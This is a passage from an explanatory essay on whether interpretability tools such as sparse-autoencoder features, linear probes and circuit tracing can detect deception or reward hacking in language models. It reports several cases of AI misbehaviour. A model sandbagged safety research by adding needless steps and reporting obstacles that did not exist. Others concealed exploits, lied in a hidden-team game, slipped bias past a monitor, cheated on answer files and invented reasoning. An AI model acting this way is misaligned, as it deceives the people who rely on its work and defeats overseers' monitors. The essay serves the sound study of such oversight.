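Stranch thought Laken's testimony was more likely to confuse jurors than to help them. A related worry is that a picture of a brain makes a poor argument look scientific, and for a while experimental evidence supported this. In 2008 the psychologists David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that readers rated the reasoning in short science articles more highly when the text came with a brain image than when it came with a bar chart.

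Robert Michael and colleagues tried to build on this finding without success, so they repeated the original study. In 2013 they published ten experiments with nearly 2,000 participants. When they pooled the results with the original data, they found that the brain image had little or no effect. Two years later, Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience in the text made explanations seem better, but adding brain pictures made no further difference.

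None of these experiments was about AI, but they suggest that if "MRI for AI" makes people overconfident, the borrowed vocabulary is a more likely cause than the colourful diagrams.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The usual analysis found spots in its brain whose signal appeared to track the emotions. This happened because the analysis tests thousands of small volumes of the brain separately. With a 5% threshold, 10,000 tests on pure noise produce about 500 false positives. The fix is to make the threshold stricter as the number of tests goes up.

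Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that a neural network with random weights, which has learned nothing, is an AI equivalent of the salmon. They randomised the weights of BERT, an older language model, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. The activations still depend on the input words, so a probe can detect "dreadful" even when the network has done nothing useful with it. Other teams have used sparse autoencoders to extract interpretable-looking features from random networks.

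The control that Méloux and colleagues propose is to apply the same method to the trained network and to $B$ randomised copies, and to count the copies, $n$, that score at least as well. The estimated probability of so good a result from random computation is then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + n}{B + 1}$$

They used 20 copies. If the trained network beats all of them, $\hat{p}$ is 1/21, or just under 5%. If only one copy matches it, $\hat{p}$ is 2/21, or nearly 10%, and the finding is not significant at the conventional 5% level.

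Three kinds of probe were tested against randomized copies of the models. For sentiment in film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were. The third test checked whether the activations of a small model called Pythia encode where places are on the map. The final layers did so better than copies that kept the original word representations but had random weights everywhere else. The control therefore ruled out many findings but not all of them, as one would hope.

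Méloux and colleagues call this "a very low bar", because they think the deeper problem is that the data often fit several explanations equally well. Suppose a model can reach an answer by either of two routes, A or B. A circuit containing only A reproduces the behaviour, and so does one containing only B. If a researcher removes A, B takes over and the answer stays the same, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that A didn't matter. Recording every activation doesn't single out one circuit as the explanation. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to specify in advance which questions an explanation should answer and how to score it, and then to report the range of explanations that fit, much as a clinical trial reports a confidence interval.

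How much this weakens the safety case depends on how the method is used. An auditor looking for a deceptive mechanism only has to find one, but an auditor who claims the mechanism is gone has to rule out a second. A probe used as a monitor only has to catch the bad cases, whether or not the model learned the concept. But if a probe on a copy of the model with random weights catches just as many, developers could get the same result by classifying the text directly. The three experiments used small models, so they are a good reason to run the control on large ones but weaker evidence of how it would come out.

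### Hendrycks and Hiscott's case against the mechanistic approach

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticised interpretability more broadly in AI Frontiers in May 2025. They argue that large AI models are complex systems, like weather or brains, and that nobody understands such systems by working up from the smallest parts, just as meteorologists don't track molecules. A modern model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long. If such a short explanation were adequate, they suggest, nobody would have needed such a large model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said that if there were simple rules for recognising pedestrians in images, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago".

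They therefore think any readable explanation has to leave out many rare, odd cases, which are often where the danger is. This is the best part of their argument. Méloux and colleagues offer a partial answer. They also regard explanations as compression, but for a chosen set of questions. An explanation of how a model handles requests about pathogens can ignore almost everything else it does. The whole explanation also doesn't have to fit in one person's head, since engineers find bugs in operating systems without remembering all the code. But this answer works only for questions somebody thought to ask, so it doesn't support the claim that a scan could find *unknown* problems.

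Hendrycks and Hiscott also list disappointing results. Images of what activates a single neuron often looked abstract unless researchers picked the good ones. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most, barely changed when researchers randomised some of a network's layers. A neuron in BERT appeared to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different collection of texts. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, but their explanation worked less well when they slightly changed the task's format. The list ends with sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind had just made a lower priority. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

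That goes too far. Several items on the list are different techniques that share a goal, so the failure of saliency maps is weak evidence about circuits. Interpretability researchers also found many of these failures themselves, by running the kind of check that the salmon study recommends. And some methods have worked. Linear probes detected a planted backdoor after safety training had failed to remove it. Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly cite that result in support of their own position, though, because a probe needs no account of the mechanism.

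Their alternative is to work from the top down. Representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to introduce, looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthens or suppresses them. They argue that individual parts can't matter that much, because models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. But this redundancy, which lets one route through a model take over from another, is also a problem for top-down methods. Top-down methods can also produce false findings, as the salmon scan did. The findings that vanished in the test by Méloux and colleagues came from probes, which similarly look for patterns across many neurons.

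Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that a real MRI can detect blood flow and show which areas of the brain are associated with certain tasks, but can't trace a person's thoughts neuron by neuron. They say an "MRI for AI" would be useful if people expected a similarly coarse picture from it. AI researchers aren't limited to blood flow as an MRI scanner is, but a neuroscientist who could record every neuron would still have to work out what the recordings meant.

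Amodei's position in 2023 was closer to Hendrycks and Hiscott's than his 2025 essay suggests. Patel put a version of the complexity objection to him, asking why studying small circuits should reveal a model's goals when economists can study restaurants, tourism and bakeries one at a time and still not know whether a recession is coming. Amodei answered that he didn't expect to understand every detail. He hoped to look at "the broad features of the model" and notice, for instance, that far too much of its computation was going into manipulation. He thought researchers would have to study the small circuits first to learn how to recognise that. Hendrycks and Hiscott would skip that step.

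## Deception features and lie detectors

In May 2024, nine months after Amodei told Patel that he hoped to spot manipulation inside a model, his company, Anthropic, reported finding features that seemed to represent it. *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* presented them as part of a catalogue of millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. Since then, features labelled as deception have done badly as detectors in the few tests that outsiders have run, while simple probes have done surprisingly well. But researchers have mostly tested the probes on lies they arranged themselves, because they have hardly any natural examples they can label with confidence.

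### Features for secrecy and betrayal in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's researchers trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the model's middle layer. The largest had 34 million features, too many to read through, so the researchers searched with prompts. They wrote texts about a concept, or had a Claude model write them (for instance, examples of "AIs pretending to be good"), and kept the features that were active on all of these texts and inactive on contrasting ones. The full paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in Anthropic's online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, lists features for secrecy, manipulation, "treacherous turns" and "biding time / hiding strength".

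The feature names are more alarming than the texts that activate them. The treacherous-turns feature was most active on passages about a company that changes its behaviour after a takeover, a platform that introduces adverts once it is dominant, and a prosecutor who breaks a promise. The biding-time feature was active on what look like film subtitles about revenge. These examples show that the model represents betrayal when it reads about it, but a lie detector needs a feature that is active when the model itself is betraying someone.

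The researchers also steered the model with some of these features. When they raised the secrecy feature to five times the highest value they had observed, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user and keep a secret. In another test, they asked Claude to forget a word. A language model can't do this, but Claude claimed that it had. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before that answer. When the researchers raised this feature to twice its observed maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

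So the features can influence whether Claude tells the truth. But forcing a feature far above its normal range shows only that the feature can produce a behaviour. A monitor depends on the feature being active whenever the behaviour happens without this intervention, which the experiment doesn't establish.

The researchers themselves wrote that the work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety", only that many seemed plausibly useful. They also thought that finding the features shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous the model was, since its vast training data included many descriptions of betrayal, flattery and killer robots. When they asked Claude how it was feeling, one of the active features represented an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. They warned against taking this as a sign of malice, because a model might use the same feature to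 explain that it is harmless. They thought it was more important to learn when such features activate, for example during jailbreaks or in a sleeper agent.

Anthropic's announcement says it "might be possible" to use these techniques to monitor AI systems for dangerous behaviours "such as deceiving the user". It says they might also provide a "test set for safety", and Amodei later attached his footnote about training to this idea. The paper describes a more ambitious long-term hope of reliably knowing whether a model is lying. According to both documents, finding all of the model's features with the same method would have taken far more computing power than training the model had. The researchers also hadn't found the circuits the features belonged to, and they still had to show that the features could improve safety.

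Data Privacy and Security Insider's headline, *Researchers Announce Breakthrough in AI Audit Capabilities* (2024), went well beyond this. The article compares the method to a CAT scan, but Anthropic's researchers had searched for features on chosen topics and found them, without auditing anything.

### Features against simpler methods

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) published a test of whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. This is easier to study than detecting deception by the model, because people can read a request and label it. A harmful request keeps its label even if a jailbreak succeeds and the model complies.

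The team worked with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, and trained detectors on about 4,000 requests, some harmful and some ordinary. To make the task harder, they wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks and turned some into innocent tasks, such as counting the words in a harmful text. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that had not appeared in training.

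A linear probe on the model's ordinary activations was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar examples. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did worse than the probe on the unfamiliar examples. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations was also significantly worse on unfamiliar examples, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some of the information the probe needed.

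This result has at least two possible explanations. The model may not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case the autoencoder had no such concept to find and the probe combined many others. Or the model may represent it as one concept that the autoencoder missed. Smith and colleagues didn't know which was true, but thought that either way the result counted against using sparse autoencoders for this kind of task. They made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

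The autoencoders were useful in one way: they quickly revealed that the harmful and harmless training examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether a request ended in a bracket. The team removed these differences before comparing the methods. Otherwise, the linear probes might have learned to detect brackets, so the autoencoders may have contributed to the probes' better results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reported that simple methods could also find flaws of this kind.

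Anthropic's 2024 comparison of the same two methods had favoured features. Anthropic built probes from the handful of examples used to find each feature. It couldn't interpret any of the probes, and most failed to steer the model. DeepMind trained its probes on thousands of labelled examples. The two results are compatible if probes outperform features only when labelled examples are plentiful. Labelled examples of deception are scarce, so features might still be useful for detecting it.

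Labels can be misleading, however, and so can good reconstructions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading types recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. In a real model the true features are unknown, so an auditor could measure how much variation an autoencoder accounts for but not how many of the features it recovers.

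Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in a position paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, that sparse autoencoders are good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for, and that the negative results come from attempts to act on concepts researchers had already chosen. The internal-conflict feature in Anthropic's forgetting test fits this argument, since the researchers said they might not have predicted it. The argument doesn't cover lie detectors, though, because they act on a concept chosen in advance.

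*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a paper by independent researchers, tested deception features more directly. The researchers adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to hidden teams, and gave each model a made-up transcript of a game in its sixth round. The model was the secret leader of the Fascist team, the other players were demanding to know its allegiance, and it would probably lose if it told the truth. All 38 models lied at least once. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, so the results show that every model could lie in the game but give little evidence of how often.

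The researchers then checked features that other people's software had labelled automatically. In Gemma, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Of the features they expected to be active, only one, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B they turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down, and the model kept lying about its team. The steering tool was working, since using it on a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

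In a second experiment, the researchers gave a model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared its activations when it made the trade with those when it refused. Without relying on labels, they found patterns that separated the two groups. They took this as a sign that unlabelled features carry useful information. But two of the most distinctive features represented quantity fields in structured data and code for executing trades. These may only reflect the presence of a trade order, which software could detect by reading the output.

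DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. If the findings hold up, the automatic labels may be poor, or the models' lies may not depend on the features with those labels. The models were also playing a game in which lying is a legitimate move, so features for betrayal may have stayed inactive because nobody was betrayed.

TechRadar's *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic researchers later found signals for "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" in one of the company's own models, which had attempted exploits and designed a "cleanup to avoid detection". This comes closer to answering the question from 2024 about when such features activate, because the model was misbehaving and not just reading about misbehaviour. The evidence supports using features to investigate suspicious episodes. Using them as an alarm would also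 require knowing how often they are active when nothing is wrong, and how often the model conceals something while they are inactive.

### Probes for lies

The language of lie detection goes back to research papers from 2023. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's activations as it processed true and false sentences. The classifier told the two apart with an average accuracy of 71% to 83%, depending on the model. It detected whether a sentence was true, as far as the model's activations showed, and not whether the model itself was lying. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues asked a model a fixed set of follow-up questions after a suspected lie and gave the answers to a simple classifier, without looking inside the model.

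The probes that detected the sleeper agents' backdoor come from Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). The method needed almost no data. The researchers recorded the model's activations when it answered "yes" to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", subtracted those for "no", and used the difference as a direction. This direction had nothing to do with code or dates, but it was enough to predict the backdoor. The researchers cautioned that natural deception might not show up as clearly.

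In February 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B in two simple settings. In one, they instructed the model to be honest or deceptive. In the other, it responded to short role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings. In one, the model acts as a stock trader, trades on a tip it isn't allowed to use, and has to explain the trade to its manager. In another, it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation.

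They measured success by the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. This was between 96% and 99.9%, depending on the test. With a cut-off at which the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. The authors concluded that probes were promising for future monitoring but did not yet perform well enough for a robust defence.

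This is a strong result for a method that takes so little compute, especially since the probe had to generalise from simple instructions to a trading scenario. The 1% figure is harder to interpret because it comes from conversations unrelated to deception. A deployed model also helps people write crime novels, explain phishing emails and prepare for negotiations. A probe that has partly learned to recognise the topic of deception would raise more false alarms in those conversations.

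### How many flags would be correct

The following figures are arithmetic, not measurements. Take again a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate, which is about as good as the best results above, and vary how common deception is. If $r$ is recall, $f$ is the false positive rate and $p$ is the proportion of answers that are deceptive, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

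For a million answers it comes out as follows:

| How common deception is | Deceptive answers caught | Honest answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

The detector is the same in every row. In a test set where half the answers are deceptive, 99% of its flags would be correct, so a laboratory result can make the detector look much more reliable than it would be in use. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for even half the flags to be correct.

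A second check can help separate real cases from false alarms. Suppose a slower method re-examines every flag, dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real cases. In the last row, that leaves about 100 false alarms and 94 real cases, so almost half of the remaining flags are correct. This takes about 10,000 re-examinations per million answers, which a company could easily manage if another AI model did them. If both methods flag fiction as lying, though, the second will confirm many of the false alarms it should dismiss.

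Proving that a detector misses almost nothing requires a different calculation. Take the 99.9% that Nanda suggested as a rough standard of high reliability, and apply it to recall. Suppose the detector's true recall were only 99.9%. The chance that it would catch every one of $n$ independent cases is $0.999^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that recall is at least 99.9%, a tester needs enough cases to make a perfect score that unlikely at any lower recall:

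$$0.999^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

The tester therefore needs about 3,000 cases without a miss, or about 4,700 if the detector misses one. For a recall of 99%, about 300 cases without a miss are enough, and for 90%, about 30.

The cases also have to be independent. Three thousand rewordings of the same insider-trading story would mostly show that the detector works on insider trading. The cases must also be of the kind that matters. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, finding 3,000 natural cases would mean searching about 30 million answers. That search would need a way to recognise deception without the detector, which would find only the cases it can catch.

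### Deciding what counts as a lie

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the main bottleneck in research on deception detectors is a shortage of examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The three were partly criticising their own field's methods, since Smith and Nanda had worked on DeepMind's comparison of features and probes, and Chughtai was a co-author of Apollo's paper.

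Smith and colleagues are interested in strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Developers can measure ordinary flattery or carelessness from a model's behaviour and train it away, but a model that knows it is being tested might hide a strategy, so a detector would be valuable. To explain how strategic deception differs from simpler kinds, Smith and colleagues borrow from research on animals. A stick insect fools birds with the shape of its body, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door, although it only wants to play in the garden, may have learned that whining opens doors and have no idea what its owner believes. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the opponent will think, and would act differently against someone who couldn't be fooled.

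The sleeper agents write insecure code when they see a certain year, which could be a reflex that involves no thoughts about deceiving anyone. A probe that detects this reflex might not detect strategic deception. A good detector of strategic deception could also fail a test built from such reflexes and look worse than it is.

Another of their examples is a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording. The summaries would look the same either way, and Smith and colleagues think telling the two explanations apart takes a serious investigation of each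 behaviour.

Role-play causes a second difficulty. Models are usually hard to provoke into lying, so researchers put them in fictional scenarios. One widely used benchmark, MASK, casts the model as a secret service agent who has to answer the President's questions about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with an invented scene, describing its own ramrod-straight posture before assuring the President that every document was safe. MASK would score this as dishonest, but Gemini may have been writing fiction, and a novelist who writes a lying character isn't lying. When the researchers asked Gemini what kind of person was most likely to have written such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an engineer, but it seldom gave that answer for prompts from real applications.

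The insider-trading scenario, one of Apollo's main tests, has the same problem because its prompt tells the model to be a trading bot called Alpha with an elaborate background. *The Secret Agenda* has this problem too. Apollo's recall figures can still be accurate, but they measure how well a probe detects a model playing a deceptive character. Nobody knows yet whether that predicts how well it would detect a model that is really deceiving someone.

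A prompt can also change what a model believes, or at least what it appears to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese company's model, expecting a simple example of a model lying about its identity. But the sentence "You can stop roleplaying now", which almost always brought Gemini back to its own identity after MASK's role-plays, rarely did so after the Qwen prompt. If Gemini had come to accept that it was Qwen, its answer was an honest mistake, and labelling it a lie would mean a detector was scored against an incorrect label.

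Smith and colleagues examine five proposed ways around these problems. One is to look for statements that the model knows to be false, whatever its reasons for making them. False statements are much easier to produce than strategic deception, but a researcher still has to know what the model believes, and fiction is just as hard to classify. Another is to read the model's chain of thought. If the model writes that it is going to mislead the user, the label is fairly clear, and the most sophisticated deception known at the time did involve such written reasoning. But a detector tested only on those cases might just be recognising the written plan, and this method would label a model honest if it deceived without writing anything down.

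Training a model to lie or to hold a false belief has a similar drawback, because researchers then have to check what the model came to believe. In more natural settings, where models write code or use software, their actions are better evidence of their beliefs than conversation is, but any one action also has more possible explanations.

A case from 2026 shows how hard it can be to label natural examples of deception. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI report that its model had been adding unnecessary steps to safety research, abandoning working solutions, and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, described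 as either safety research or capabilities work. The model met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on the tasks described as safety research and about 16% on those described as capabilities work.

That looks like the secret sabotage that deception detectors are meant to catch. But Marcus Williams, a researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that there was no evidence it was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model found the tasks dubious and didn't want to refuse them openly. If a probe had flagged nothing during these sessions, nobody could tell whether it had missed a lie or there was no lie to detect.

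The remaining workaround is to hope that probes trained on simple lies will generalise to strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that this might happen, since machine learning has often benefited from this kind of luck. But they object that nobody can test it yet, and a developer will need evidence before taking an expensive step such as stopping a deployment because a probe fired. Generalisation would also be more likely if deception had a common internal mechanism. They imagine a model that is just an enormous table of stored answers, some of which could be lies, with no internal pattern to distinguish them. Real models aren't like this, and the success of probes so far suggests that different lies share some internal structure, at least among the kinds researchers have been able to stage.

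A defender of probes can reply that a detector doesn't have to be certified to be useful, and the authors agree that one with any signal at all could help with monitoring. The lack of examples is most serious when a developer wants to draw a conclusion from a probe that hasn't flagged anything.

### Detecting cheating, and training against the detector

One way to make progress is to study a behaviour that is easier to confirm than deception, such as reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it earns a high score in training or testing without doing the task as intended, for example by finding the answer key. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reported a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour. The company built probes that it says can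 detect reward hacking efficiently, in real time and at scale. A probe can't show that a model "knows" it is cheating, because the signal could reflect either that awareness or just the steps that cheating involves. This uncertainty matters less for catching cheating than for catching lies, since investigators can usually check what the model did.

On 5 November Goodfire went further and used signals from probes to train models. Booth described the work for TIME in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Goodfire gave models maths puzzles together with a file of answers, and told them not to open it. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, so the models learned to look in the file almost every time. When Goodfire also penalised them whenever a probe detected reward hacking, they almost never looked. The effect carried over to chess problems, where a model given ordinary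 training on the puzzles looked at the answers 99% of the time and one trained with the penalty looked less than 1% of the time. A similar penalty on a model's internal concept of sycophancy made the model less inclined to flatter.

These models were about 1/300th the size of the most capable systems, and it is not yet known whether the method works on the complicated tasks that large models train on. The chess result is still encouraging, because if the models had only learned to avoid one file in one kind of puzzle, they probably would not have behaved differently at chess.

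Some researchers treat training on internal signals as taboo, because the model may go on cheating with activations that a probe doesn't detect. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with monitors that read a model's outputs, where a monitor that is useful early in training may later stop detecting reward hacking.

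Goodfire's co-author Thomas Fel replied that a pattern that has changed is not necessarily lost. In the company's experiments, recalibrating the probe could make the pattern detectable again. Where that failed, he said, more advanced statistical tools could recognise combinations of signals that a simple probe missed. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, was more guarded and spoke of "possible hurdles with loss of monitorability".

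Fel's reply works well for the maths puzzles. Records show whether a model opened a file, so researchers know that the cheating stopped and didn't just become invisible to the probe. They can also recalibrate the probe with new examples of cheating. They would have neither advantage with strategic deception. If a penalty made a deception probe stop flagging a model, they would need other evidence that the model had become honest, and newly confirmed lies to recalibrate the probe.

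Hu and colleagues propose a way to use a detector without penalising what it finds. When a monitor flags an attempt as cheating, their method confines what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. In their experiments this prevented cheating, including kinds that the monitor couldn't detect, while the models still learned the intended task. The experiments used small models and simple monitors that read outputs instead of activations. If the method also works with probes, developers could use probes during training without directly rewarding the model for evading them.

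## Announcements that a model's thoughts can be traced

A probe can show that a concept is present in a model's activations, but not how the model arrived at the concept or used it. Anthropic has twice announced a way to trace this process. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarised two papers by the company's researchers, and a July 2026 announcement described a kind of shared workspace inside newer Claude models. Both announcements rely heavily on demonstrations with single short prompts.

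### From neurons to a wiring diagram

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method behind the first announcement. A language model consists mainly of attention layers, which move information between pieces of text, and banks of neurons, which process the information at each piece. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the neurons. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of later layers. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model, had 30 million features.

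On a given prompt, a feature's contribution to a later feature is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, so it adds 2. Another feature with an activation of 3 and a connection of weight −0.2 subtracts 0.6, which brings the total to 1.4. Software calculates these contributions all the way to the model's next word and discards the least important features and connections. A researcher then groups similar features by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which concepts led to which.

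The sums work only because the researchers hold some things fixed. They copy the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. Where the transcoder fails to reproduce the neurons' output, they add the difference back as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. With these corrections, the substitute gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, but it may compute that output differently. The graph is therefore a hypothesis about Haiku, and the researchers test it by changing activations in Haiku itself.

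### Dallas and the rabbit

In the second paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to about ten behaviours, including the Dallas example that Amodei used in his essay. The prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and Haiku answers "Austin". Haiku might have memorised this from similar sentences or worked out the state first.

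The graph showed the chain that Amodei described, with Texas as the step between Dallas and Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". If Haiku had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, replacing the Texas features would not have changed its answer.

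The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku both reasons in two steps and uses a shortcut.

In the rhyme example, Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break, before the second line began. They had expected Haiku to improvise until the last word and then pick one that rhymed. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected "green", a feature from another poem, it wrote a line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme. The same change had no effect at other positions. Suppressing "rabbit" also altered words in the middle of the line, so Haiku was writing towards the planned word.

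To see whether this worked in other poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. This shows that Haiku can write towards a word somebody else supplies. The researchers found words that Haiku had planned itself in only about half of the poems they investigated. They didn't know whether the transcoder had missed planned words in the rest or Haiku doesn't always plan.

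### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter. They write that even in those examples, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

No single number measures the share of computation that the method captures. In one test, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the neurons in a small 18-layer research model with transcoder features. The altered model's top choice of next token matched the original's half the time, on prompts filtered to exclude easy or wrong predictions. The transcoder's reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Haiku.

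The graphs also omit steps that happen in the attention layers. Asked in which year World War II ended, with three options, Haiku correctly chose (B), 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that is active on text following "(B)", but did not show how Haiku knew that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many such cases the graphs are "essentially useless". In a separate test, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for password-stealing software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. An auditor would particularly want to understand how a model responds to prompts like this one.

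The work is also slow. When the method succeeds, a trained researcher usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting later tests. If failed attempts also take two hours, one satisfying account takes about eight hours, for a prompt of perhaps a few dozen words, while the written reasoning of current models is thousands of words long.

Lindsey and colleagues "caution against exaggerating our methods' readiness" for audits, because the method would quite likely miss the computation that mattered. They say that in a safety case, failing to find problems would be only a very modest reason to think a model less dangerous.

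### From one poem to "Claude plans ahead"

| Subject | The papers | Anthropic's post | Fortune's article |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dallas | Two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut | Combining facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response" | Not mentioned |
| Rhymes | Planned words found in about half the poems | "Claude plans ahead" | Planning in "certain kinds of tasks" |
| Success rate | About a quarter of prompts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
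| Audits | Would quite likely miss important computation | "new possibilities for auditing AI systems" | "new possibilities for auditing AI systems" |

The research paper already generalizes from single prompts to the model as a whole. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs" and say they can't guarantee that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere. But their introduction also says that Haiku "routinely" reasons in several steps internally, and a few successful examples can't show how often it does so. In its post, Anthropic left out the shortcut in the Dallas example and the half of the poems where planning wasn't found. It did clearly state other limits, including that the method captures only a fraction of the computation and takes a few hours of work even on short prompts.

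Kahn's (2025) Fortune article, *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*, was more careful about planning than the post was, but less careful about scope. Kahn wrote that the researchers had resolved key questions about how Claude "and probably most other LLMs" work, although they had traced circuits in only two models, both Anthropic's. He compared the tool to functional MRI, whereas Anthropic had compared it to a microscope. The MRI comparison fits the coarse results but leaves out the interventions, which are the best evidence in the papers. Kahn listed the method's main gaps, including attention, at the end of the article.

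Kahn also reported that Claude can lie about its reasoning to please a user. The researchers had given Claude a hard maths problem with a hint about the answer, and it invented intermediate steps that led to the hinted answer. Anthropic called this motivated reasoning. Whether Claude lied depends on what it believed it was doing, which the graph doesn't show. In a related example, Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, and Anthropic found "no evidence at all" of the calculation. Kahn mistakenly wrote that this finding came from an easy question. The method misses too much to prove on its own that a calculation didn't happen, though Lindsey and colleagues also tested their account of unfaithful reasoning by changing the prompt.

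Joshua Batson, one of the researchers, told Kahn that in "another year or two" people would know more about how these models think than about how people think, because "we can just do all the experiments we want". That would be between March 2026 and March 2027. He didn't say how anyone would compare the two kinds of knowledge.

### Reading words from the middle of a model

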